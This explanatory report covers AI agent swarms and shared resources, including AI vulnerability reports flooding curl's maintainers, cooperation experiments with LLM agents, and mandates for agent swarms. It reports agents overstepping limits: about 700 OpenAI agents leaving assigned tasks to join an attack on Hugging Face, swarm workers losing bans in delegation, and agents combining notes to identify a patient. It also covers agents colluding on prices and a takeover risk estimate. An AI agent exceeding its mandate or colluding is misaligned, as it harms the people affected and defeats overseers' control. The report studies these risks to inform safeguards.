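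Some of this backlog is harmless. Maintainers may fix a flaw without announcing it or decide it is not worth fixing, and many of the reports were recent. But recent reports cannot explain all of it. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 61% of the flaws reported by then would have had no known patch more than five months later.

Outside security firms checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94% as real, so false alarms were not the main problem. The 94% includes some flaws that maintainers already knew about or would not want to fix. Anthropic says that human checking limits how many flaws it can report, and that it has confirmed many that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It sent 3,225 of its reports (63%) to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases at their request, so those maintainers had to do the checking themselves.

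Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. On average, each serious flaw took two weeks to patch. Companies fixing their own code went much faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws with Anthropic's security tool for business customers in the first three weeks after its release. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to free software usually depending on volunteers, who have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix.

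Outsiders cannot fully check these figures. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, called it odd that so few flaws had been patched and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret. It now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report. People can use the fingerprint to confirm later that Anthropic has not changed the details, but not to judge whether the flaw matters.

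### What happened at curl

Billions of devices contain curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Its maintainers have dealt with both worthless and useful AI reports.

The worthless reports came first. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve reports to curl in one week through HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, and the project could not confirm any of them. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote that he felt he had done nothing but handle reports that week. Some good reports also arrived by other routes.

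Stenberg tried several ways to stop the flood, according to the Linux news site LWN. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people failed because they could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only somewhat. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

By April the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that worthless reports were no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports now described a confirmed vulnerability, up from less than 5% in 2025. But reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. If the confirmed share tripled while the number of reports doubled, the project had about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend.

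By April 2026, a report was arriving every 20 hours on average (*[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026* (2026)). In June, Stenberg apologised to other contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes (*[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026* (2026)). A count of vulnerabilities fixed would not include the delay to these other improvements.

In late October, curl joined a free Anthropic service that scans important software. *curl on OSS-Scanner* describes the first result, an email on 5 November that listed 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg filed them over several days to spread out the work for his team.

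| Maintainers' verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 identified a real problem, but most were problems that no user had ever run into, and the scanner had labelled all of them vulnerabilities. The project had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate is not strictly comparable with earlier rates. The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have created the flaw that the report warned about. When Stenberg wrote about the episode, eleven of the bugs still needed attention, and he was considering whether to stay in the programme if later findings were as trivial.

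Curl's maintainers can't ignore such reports. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023, and the project brought its next release forward to fix it. At one report every 20 hours, curl receives about 440 a year. If one of them describes a serious flaw, the maintainers have to check them all or find a reliable way to identify that one.

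### More code than people can review

Paid programmers face the same shortage of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI, measured by the number of pull requests. These are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they go in. The company provided AI tools without spending limits.

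Ten months later, each active developer was producing about twice as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total had grown 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The table applies the study's percentages to a starting total of 100 pull requests.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
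| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold. Automated review covered much of this shortfall, rising from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. For half of all pull requests, the only human review was still an approval without comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Neither the share of changes that developers later reversed nor the rate of follow-up fixes rose. This is some evidence that the company could safely use less human review. But these measures miss security flaws that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to change in a few years.

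The researchers treat the company's gains as an upper bound on what others should expect. The increase linked to adopting AI was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could have been due to chance. Much free software is old, so its maintainers may gain less from their own AI tools than this company did on its newer projects, but outsiders can send them just as much work.

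Public projects also have gaps in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined free AI software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI rather than how reviewers treat AI code. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It was already only about 50% for this group in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole difference.

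AI-written changes may also take longer to review. At He and colleagues' company, these changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, after adjusting for size, though they needed no more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code.

### More releases without more use

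In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied software work from writing code to people using it. They compared the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with records of their AI use. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

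The gains shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% increase in coding led to 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Across four app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain this as a weak-link problem, in which the slowest stage limits the whole process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0.25 means not easily. In a standard formula with that elasticity, where A is AI effort, H is human effort and both have equal weight:

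output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

Suppose AI effort and human effort both start at 1. If AI effort rises by 180% and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows why a project with too few reviewers gains little from a larger swarm.

App downloads are an imperfect measure of public benefit. People have limited time for new apps, so a new one may only take users from another. A patch to software that people already use can help everyone who installs it without raising app downloads.

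Stenberg (2026) describes how hard that can be. A large US power company found an old copy of curl's code library, with publicly known flaws, on its Windows computers and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another program had installed that copy, and replacing it with a slightly different build could crash that program. Only the program's maker could safely replace it. Agents could help the company find which program used the file, but the maker would still have to release an update.

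### Help that nobody asked for

An instruction such as "do something useful for free software" lets a swarm choose its own task. The agents can count how much they produce, but they may have no way to learn whether anyone wants it.

In November 2026, Stenberg came across a version of curl that agents had rewritten in Rust, a programming language that prevents certain memory errors. The work reportedly cost $8,600 and took a little over three weeks. Nobody had contacted him about it. The agents turned 185,000 lines of code into 340,000, and in the same period the original project fixed more than 200 bugs that the copy still had.

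The rewrite had a sensible purpose, since Rust would probably have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project had confirmed in 2026. But the other 67 would remain, and somebody would have to maintain the copy for years. Unless its makers plan to do that, the copy is an interesting experiment but not much of a public good. They could have found out what curl's maintainers needed before spending the money.

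Small acts of help can also add up to a large burden, even when each one looks harmless and takes the sender almost no effort. If a swarm sends 1,000 friendly messages to strangers and each takes two minutes to read and dismiss, the recipients lose about 33 hours in total.

Volunteer encyclopedias face the same problem. Suppose a swarm writes 1,000 articles overnight, each with ten references. If an editor needs three minutes to check that a reference supports its claim, checking them all would take 500 hours. The editors could delete everything unread, but they would lose any good articles. If they published it all unread, readers may trust false claims because the encyclopedia is usually reliable. Editors could use a swarm's work much more easily if it suggested 20 corrections a week, each with the relevant passage from its source.

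Public consultations have a further difficulty because the number of comments can influence a decision. Suppose a ministry receives 20,000 comments on a farming rule, most of them written by agents and repeating the same five arguments. Officials can use software to group the repeated arguments, but they can no longer use the number of comments to measure public support.

Officials may also miss the most useful comments. If ten farmers describe a problem that nobody else has noticed, officials who read 500 comments at random have only a 22% chance of seeing even one of the ten. Software that groups comments could make this worse if it files an unusual comment under a common argument. Officials could reduce that risk by reading the comments that fit their groups least well.

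### Ways to reduce the burden

**Sending patches with reports.** A patch can save maintainers the work of writing one, but they still have to review it. If they reject it, they have spent time on the review and must write their own. If the patch is usable with probability p, it saves time on average when:

p > time to review the patch ÷ time to write one

If a patch takes an hour to review and four hours to write, reviewing generated patches saves time only if more than one in four is usable. Anthropic's scanner found 41 real problems in curl. At these rates, writing every patch by hand would take 164 hours, while reviewing the scanner's patches would take 41 hours if all were usable. If only a third were usable, reviewing them and writing replacements for the rest would take about 150 hours, saving only about 14.

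Some of the scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to work out the fix. A patch that comes with a new test is easier to review, because the maintainers can confirm that the test fails without the patch and passes with it. They still have to read the test, since a bad patch may pass a faulty one.

Asking a project for permission first lets it say what kind of help it wants and when, but does not give it more time. Curl's maintainers had asked for the scan and still received 45 claims in one email. A more specific agreement could have helped, such as five reports a week, starting with the most serious.

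Keeping reports short is one of the easiest ways for someone running a swarm to help maintainers. Stenberg complains that AI reports are always too long, whatever the problem. If an agent cuts the average reading time from 30 minutes to 15, maintainers can read twice as many reports in the same time.

**Limiting submissions.** A limit on submissions protects maintainers but doesn't fix the flaws that would have been reported. In July 2026, curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month. The maintainers took time off, reviewed changes that had been waiting and enjoyed the work again. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. When the month ended, he knew of no serious incident, but attackers don't disclose the flaws they find, and the pause may only have delayed some of the reports.

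A weekly limit for each sender would be less drastic. A swarm that can send only five reports a week has a reason to choose the best five. But limits work only if the project can recognise the sender, and Stenberg's experience with bans suggests that people will open new accounts. Limits would work better on large companies such as Anthropic, which have a reputation to protect.

The effect of removing rewards is also hard to judge. Worthless reports to curl largely disappeared after it stopped paying for reports, but AI tools were improving at the same time and the project changed how it received reports. The total number of reports went up, so money was clearly not the only reason people sent them.

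Letting agents sort the reports works well when most reports are false. If 15% of the 50 daily reports are real, and an agent passes on 90% of the real ones and 20% of the false ones, the maintainers receive about 15 reports a day, which they have time to judge. They then confirm nearly seven real flaws a day instead of three, but the agent wrongly rejects about five real ones a week.

Sorting helps much less when most reports are right. If 90% are real, the same agent passes on about 41 of the 50, twice as many as the maintainers can judge. That is closer to curl's current situation. Agents would then have to rank real problems by importance, which is harder. In the May results from Project Glasswing, outside experts agreed with the model's rating of "high" or "critical" for only 62% of the flaws they checked, even though 91% were real.

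Agents could also combine duplicate reports. Stenberg says that curl now receives very detailed reports of the same flaw from different people, as one would expect when they use similar models. If ten people report one flaw, combining their reports removes nine from the queue without rejecting a real problem. But agents might mistakenly combine reports of two similar flaws, and the maintainers might then fix only one.

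Since late October 2026, curl has handled reports of less serious flaws in public, so that anyone can help assess them and write patches. The project keeps more serious reports private because attackers can read public ones too. Public reports may also reduce duplicates, because finders can check whether someone has already reported a flaw. But someone must review the new helpers' work, and if they all send AI-written patches, the backlog may just move from assessing reports to reviewing patches.

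Paying for more maintainer time is the only one of these remedies that directly increases how much work a project can handle. In the example with 50 reports a day, the project needs two and a half times as much reviewing time to keep up, not counting the time to write patches.

Companies that depend on free software have been slow to provide that money. During curl's July break, customers with support contracts still received help, which gave other companies a reason to buy a contract, though none did. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried. But each company may have hoped that another would pay, as Bob and Sally did with the radio station, so the lack of new contracts is weak evidence of how much they value the software.

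People who run swarms could pay part of the cost of handling their reports. If a maintainer's time is worth $100 an hour and each report takes five hours to judge and fix, the project spends $500 on a flaw that an agent may have found for much less. An organisation with $100,000 for free software security could spend $20,000 on finding flaws and $80,000 on maintainers' time, enough to handle 160 reports, instead of spending it all on finding flaws. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by partnering with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that helps maintainers process reports.

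## Agents with different owners and a shared resource

Every company that relies on curl is better off if the others pay to maintain it. Agents could spread this problem to much more of the work that charities, firms and public bodies share. Even if each organisation's agents do exactly what it wants, all the organisations may end up worse off. For example, the agents might send so many requests to a free medical database that it stops working for everyone.

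Something like this has already happened to small code-hosting websites. Crawlers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) competed to download AI training data and sent so much traffic that some sites went offline, according to Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*.

A single organisation can have this problem too. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that agents under common control can still pursue separate aims that together produce a poor result. But a single organisation can change its agents' instructions, whereas separate owners first have to agree.

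### The public goods game

Economists study this problem with a simple game. Each of n players starts with the same amount and decides how much to give to a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by a number r and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing:

payoff = amount kept + (r × total given ÷ n)

The value of r is above 1, so every gift makes the group richer, but it is below n, so the giver gets back less than it gave.

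Suppose four organisations each have 10 units of agent time, and r is 1.6.

| How many give all 10 units | Each giver ends with | Each keeper ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 16 | – |
| Three | 12 | 22 |
| Two | 8 | 18 |
| One | 4 | 14 |
| None | – | 10 |

Each unit given returns 0.4 to every player, so giving 10 units leaves the giver 6 units worse off, whatever the others do. An organisation that counts only its own payoff will therefore give nothing. If all four reason this way, each ends with 10 instead of 16.

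A charity that values benefits to the other three as much as its own has no dilemma, because each unit it gives produces 1.6 units of benefit. The problem is worse among firms, or among charities with different missions. It also grows with the number of players if r stays the same. With 40 players, each unit given returns 0.04 to the giver.

### GovSim: five agents and a lake

A shared lake of fish creates a temptation similar to that of a public good, although each fish caught leaves fewer for others. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) used such a lake to test models in a simulation called GovSim. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the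 fishery collapses.

The agents can take 10 tons each per month forever. If they take 12 each, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and they catch the last fish in the third month. Each ends up with 32 tons, compared with 120 tons over a year at 10 tons a month. Even a purely selfish agent should therefore want the group to limit its catch.

The researchers also tested a shared pasture and a polluted river using the same mathematics, and ran each model 15 times across the scenarios. GPT-4o, the best of 15 models, sustained the resource for 12 months in 8 of its 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7, and most models never did. The game had no formal sanctions, but agents could criticise each other. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%.

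Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same helped considerably. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording of this prompt, which includes the sustainable limit. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from agents not having to calculate the limit themselves.

These models are now old, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes. But better arithmetic does not remove the incentive to keep everything in the public goods game, because that is how a selfish player earns the most.

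### Do stronger models give less?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the multiplier r was 1.6. Before each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away. The agents could not send messages.

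| Players | Average gift out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% |

Models trained to reason at length, such as o1-mini, generally gave less. Allowing sanctions was clearly not enough, since o3-mini always chose the group that allowed them and still gave only about half of its tokens. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite.

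Reasoning may no longer explain differences in how much models cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six models in four games, including a one-round public goods game with three players and a multiplier (r) of 1.5. In that game, with no sanctions or other arrangement to encourage cooperation, the newer models almost always kept everything, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o did so about 80% of the time.

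The two experiments also gave agents different instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell agents what to aim for, while Tewolde and colleagues told them to maximise their own points. In a single round, an agent with that instruction should give nothing. Tewolde and colleagues' result therefore shows that agents will free-ride on behalf of a selfish principal, but it does not show what they would do for a charity that asked them to consider everyone.

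Instructions made a large difference to cooperation in Willis and colleagues' experiments. They asked three recent small models to write strategies as computer programs, which let them test groups of up to 256 players. The instructions were either "collective", such as to be altruistic, or "selfish". Players could not sanction or message each other, and each saw only how many others had cooperated in the last round. The table shows how often the public goods strategies cooperated, averaged over every possible history of a short four-player game.

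| Model | Collective instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |

The researchers then simulated 512 users who copied the model and instruction of users whose agents earned more. They measured the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
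|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if half the group contributes | 57% | 23% |
| Sharing a resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, much of this collapse comes from the rules. With r fixed at 2, a player who gives one unit loses 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64, so people would probably give less in the larger group too. But a free database with thousands of users is more like the larger group, and its owner can't rely on each user to hold back.

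### Do copies of one model cooperate more than mixed groups?

An agent might cooperate with a copy of itself because it expects both to reach the same decision. Suppose that, in the earlier example, if one agent gives its 10 units, each of the other three also gives with probability b, and if it keeps them, the others keep theirs. The agent can expect 4 + 12b units if it gives and 10 if it doesn't, so giving has the higher expected return when b is above 0.5. Decision theorists disagree about this argument because one agent's choice does not cause the others'.

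In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate more with players similar to themselves. They told nine models how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, in a two-player game without sanctions. Six models never cooperated at 0% and always did at 100%, with most of the change coming by 60–80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped at higher scores. The researchers collected only ten answers for each setting, so small differences mean little.

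Cooperation was much harder to achieve in a public goods game with more than two players. Some models cooperated even when the similarity score was random noise. A dishonest firm could exploit this by claiming that its agent was a copy of a charity's agent and then contributing nothing.

The agents in these experiments were told that they were alike, so the results do not show whether copies cooperate more without being told. GovSim gives some reason to doubt that they do, since all its groups were made up of copies and most groups destroyed the resource. A direct test would compare a group of four copies with a group of four different models, using the same game and instructions. Outside such a test, copies owned by different organisations would have different instructions and information, which would make their choices less alike.

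Copies can also fail together, as they do in votes. If a database slows down and every copy immediately repeats its request, the repeated requests could turn a brief delay into a failure.

### Do results from games carry over to real work?

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games, usually in two groups of five. They then gave teams of the same models a shared budget of $0.50 to $10 to analyse data and write a scientific report. Another model scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

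The researchers conclude that behaviour in games robustly predicts results at work, but the direction often changes. After adjusting for general ability, models that gave one standard deviation more to their group in the public goods game wrote reports that scored 0.05 lower for accuracy and 0.27 lower for completeness, but 0.15 higher for quality. Someone who chose the most generous model for a science project might therefore get a less accurate report.

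Results were more consistent in a game where each player's output multiplies the others'. Models that took more from that game's shared pool did worse on all three measures. But the analysis uses 11 characteristics to explain differences among only 41 models, so it is hard to separate the effect of each characteristic. For example, taking more from a shared resource predicted much higher quality in a game without sanctions and much lower quality in nearly the same game with sanctions.

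The science teams also had a common task and, in effect, one principal, so the study provides little evidence about whether a drug company's agents would share data with a charity's. Researchers could test this by giving agents from real organisations separate goals and a shared computing budget, then measuring the work completed and how much of the budget each organisation used. For now, the games are better for finding possible problems than for predicting how often they will occur.

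### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among agents into three kinds, which need different remedies.

Miscoordination means that agents want the same thing but choose actions that don't fit together. In one experiment, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. One was trained to follow the American convention of moving right, and the other was trained to move left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Agreeing on a convention would solve the problem, because neither model gains by breaking it.

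Conflict occurs when agents with different goals miss an outcome that would be better for all of them. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If thousands of agents did this with vaccination appointments, clinics would look fully booked and then have empty rooms. A convention against double booking would not be enough, because each user would still gain by breaking it. The clinics could require a deposit or allow each patient only one booking.

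Collusion means agents cooperate when they should compete. Suppose three companies' agents bid to supply a hospital with a drug, and competition would bring the price down to £8 a dose. If the agents learn that undercutting only makes the others cut their prices too, they may all settle on £12 without discussing it. A hospital that buys 100,000 doses would pay £400,000 more. Hammond and colleagues use the German petrol market as a case study of collusion by algorithms.

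They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, but warn that more capable agents could make conflict and collusion worse. A more capable agent finds a shared convention more easily, but also finds more ways to exploit a free service or keep prices high.

### Rules for a commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that communities can manage shared fisheries, pastures and water for generations without destroying them. Successful communities usually decide who may use the resource, let users help make the rules, watch what people take, and start with small penalties and raise them for repeated offences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies similar ideas to agents from different organisations. It argues that everyone has to be bound by the same controls, because an agent told to restrain itself will lose out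 to agents without that instruction.

If a database can answer a million requests a day, each of 50 organisations could have a daily quota of 20,000. The owner can count requests automatically and slow down anyone who exceeds the limit, which is much easier than watching fishing boats. But a dishonest organisation could open ten accounts, and equal quotas make little sense during an epidemic, when one health agency may need half the capacity.

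Penalties work only if the agents' owners expect to pay them. In the four-player game, giving costs a player 6, so a fine above 6 for keeping everything makes giving worthwhile. If the group catches only one offender in four, the fine has to exceed 24, more than twice what each player started with. Better monitoring would usually be more practical than such a large fine.

Agents may also use sanctions badly. Kumar and colleagues report that sanctions between players reduce overuse by 30–60% in experiments with people. In their own tests, however, models did slightly worse in the shared-resource game when they could punish members of their group. Rules that software enforces may therefore be safer than asking agents to punish each other.

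Quotas also only limit how much people take, so they do not make anyone pay for a proof or a software repair that everyone can use for free.

### Reputation and binding agreements

Tewolde and colleagues compared several arrangements that could encourage giving. They scored each one from 0% (everyone acts selfishly) to 100% (everyone cooperates), averaging over four games and every combination of the six models.

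| Arrangement | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The same players meet repeatedly | 59% |
| Players change, but each can see a partner's record | 32% |
| Players can also see the records of a partner's earlier partners | 23% |
| A mediator acts for everyone who agrees | 70% |
| A contract sets payments between players | 80% |

Reputation worked poorly, and giving agents more information made it work worse. Agents even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. In practice, an owner can also give a badly behaved agent a new name to escape its record. Attaching the record to the organisation would help, though a new charity would then start with no reputation.

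A mediator can solve the four-player game by collecting 10 units from each player if all four agree and nothing otherwise. Each player then ends up with 16 units if all agree and 10 if anyone refuses, so no one gains by refusing. But a single refusal stops the project. If the mediator needs only three players to agree, those three get 12 each and the fourth gets 22, so each player has a reason to be the one who refuses.

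When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to more successful models, cooperation rose to 90–100% with repeated meetings, mediators or contracts. Copying success had nearly destroyed cooperation in Willis and colleagues' large groups, which had no such arrangements. This suggests that these arrangements can change which behaviour succeeds. However, Tewolde and colleagues' games had only two or three players and known payoffs. Four charities would find it much harder to agree on how much a medical review is worth to each of them.

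### A register of work in progress

Charities with the same goal may be able to coordinate using only a public list of who is doing what. Suppose ten charities each choose one of ten urgent medical reviews at random. On average, they will cover only about 6.5 of the ten, because some will choose the same review. If they all ask the same model which review matters most, they may all choose the same one. With a public register, each could pick a review that nobody had started. PROSPERO, an international register of planned systematic reviews, already serves this purpose for human reviewers.

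Agents would make such a register easier to abuse. One swarm could claim thousands of reviews in an hour and finish none, so claims would need to expire and each organisation would need a limit on how many it could make. Some groups would also hide their plans because they feared a race like the one over the Navier–Stokes equations.

Nor does a register make anyone pay for the work that nobody claims.

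### Markets for agents

Agents could also buy and sell scarce resources, as in the market for science that Tomašev and colleagues propose. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. The sandbox's permeability is how much it and the human economy affect each other. Because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, people will often be unable to supervise trades as they happen, so safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

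A medical database could charge more per request when it is busy. An agent updating an old review would then wait until night, while one working on an outbreak would pay for an immediate answer. Unlike a fixed quota, this pricing would let urgent requests go first without an official having to judge each one.

As in the market for science, richer users could outbid charities. To prevent this, the database's operator could give public-interest users credits that nobody can buy. This would make the market less permeable, but the credits would not pay for more servers, and someone would have to decide who counts as a public-interest user.

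Markets work much less well for public goods, such as a published proof. A mediator that collects money in advance and refunds it if too few organisations contribute would help more than a market price.

Arrangements that help charities cooperate can also help companies collude. Drug suppliers could use a register like the one charities use to see who is reviewing which disease to find out who is bidding for which hospital contract. Repeated meetings and binding payments could also help suppliers keep prices high. A public body that sets up such a system would therefore have to decide which organisations may join and what their agents may agree on, and keep records that a competition authority can inspect.

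## Keeping a swarm within its mandate and answering for its actions

Suppose a public health agency wants a swarm to correct errors in its database of weekly infection counts. Few people would object to that aim, but it does not settle what the agents may do. If a small hospital appears to have had 1,200 measles cases in a week, an agent could help correct the figure by looking for a typing mistake in the hospital's report. It could also help by opening patient records and counting the cases, phoning the ward, or logging in with a password that somebody left in a shared file.

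The agency therefore needs a mandate, which sets out the actions and resources it has authorised. The mandate should also specify when the agents must stop and who answers for them.

| Part of the mandate | Example for the database |
|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Read the counts and the hospitals' reports, and propose corrections with a source for each. Do not open patient records, contact hospitals or change the live database |
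| Resources | Up to 100 agents, $2,000 of computing and one read-only account |
| Stopping conditions | Stop after 48 hours or when the money runs out. Pause if the swarm proposes more than 5,000 corrections |
| Accountable person | The head of data quality, who approves corrections and can stop the swarm at any time |

The limit of 5,000 corrections guards against a misunderstanding shared among the agents. If the database holds a million figures and earlier audits found errors in 0.2% of them, the agency should expect about 2,000 corrections. A swarm that proposes 50,000 has probably mistaken weekly totals for daily ones and is changing figures that were right.

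The accountable person also needs enough time to check the work. Checking 2,000 corrections at two minutes each takes 67 hours. If the head of data quality has one afternoon, an approval step like the one Defra used for its policy reviews would become a formality.

Software can enforce some of these limits. An agent with a read-only account cannot change the live database, whatever it decides to do. Other limits are hard to turn into software. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of safety rules for agents. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A rule against revealing patients' identities is hard to encode because leaving out names may not be enough. If a published count lists one case of a rare disease in a village of 200 people, the neighbours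 may know who it is.

### How a group can leave its mandate

A swarm can break a rule that each of its agents would normally follow, because instructions change as agents pass them on. The orchestrator might tell a worker to "confirm this count using the best available source" and leave out the ban on opening patient records. The worker might then open them without knowing that this breaks a rule. If each of 100 workers has a 1% chance of receiving instructions without the ban, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. With 1,000 workers, at least one almost certainly will.

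Agents may also adopt each other's aims. If one agent writes that the team must get the error count to zero by noon, others may treat this as part of the job and delete figures they cannot confirm.

A swarm's departures from its mandate are hardest to notice when each action looks harmless. For example, one agent lists the villages with a single case of a disease, another adds the patients' ages, and a third finds a local news story about a sick teacher. No agent has opened a patient record, but their combined notes identify the patient.

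*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with lone agents on 12 tasks. The teams worked as either a consultancy proposing business solutions or a software company building products. They were better than lone agents at reaching the business goals but worse at following the ethical rules the researchers used to judge them. The transcripts suggest that agents working on a narrow part of a job overlooked rules that applied to the whole job. Agents that did follow the rules often failed to correct those that did not.

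Lone agents still looked more ethical when the researchers left out refusals, so a higher refusal rate would not fully explain the difference. People who labelled a set of results without knowing which kind of system had produced them also found this difference. The experiments used business tasks, so they do not show how often a swarm would break a health agency's rules, but they give reason to doubt that adding agents will make a swarm police itself.

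In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately began communicating, and about 700 of them went outside their assigned tasks and joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside review led by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

Rules for delegation can reduce these risks. Software can give every worker the original text of the mandate, so that workers don't have to rely on the orchestrator's summary. An agent that creates another should be able to pass on only the permissions it has. It can narrow the job, for example to one region, but only the accountable person can widen it. Workers should treat each other's messages as information, not instructions.

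These rules would not stop the three agents that identified the teacher, since each stayed within its own permissions. The agency would have to examine their combined notes before anyone shared them.

### Is the danger in the agents or in their surroundings?

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026), an article in *Noema* magazine, argues that safety depends on the environment that agents share as well as on each agent's values. Bariach and Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with the only catch. If those ten crews suffer no penalty, fewer boats will turn back next time. They fear that agents will work in similar conditions, without the laws and reputations that restrain people. They still consider it essential to train each model to be safe.

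Something similar could happen in the health agency's swarm if the orchestrator gives more work to the agents that submit the most corrections. An agent that checks one source per correction will submit more than an agent that checks three, so the less careful agents would do most of the work. The agency could prevent this by counting only corrections that pass review, which wouldn't require retraining a model.

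The fishing story is an analogy rather than evidence. Willis and colleagues' simulations give it some support, because cooperation collapsed in large groups when users copied whichever agents earned the most. But an agency that controls all its agents can change their incentives much more easily than anyone can change incentives across the whole internet.

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and formerly led safety at the US government's main AI agency, is much more worried. In lectures in November 2026, speaking for himself, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no longer stop them. If companies developed AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thought the chance would be "something like a coin flip". He hoped it would be much lower in practice, and said that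 nobody has a quantitative model or a set of similar past events from which to calculate it.

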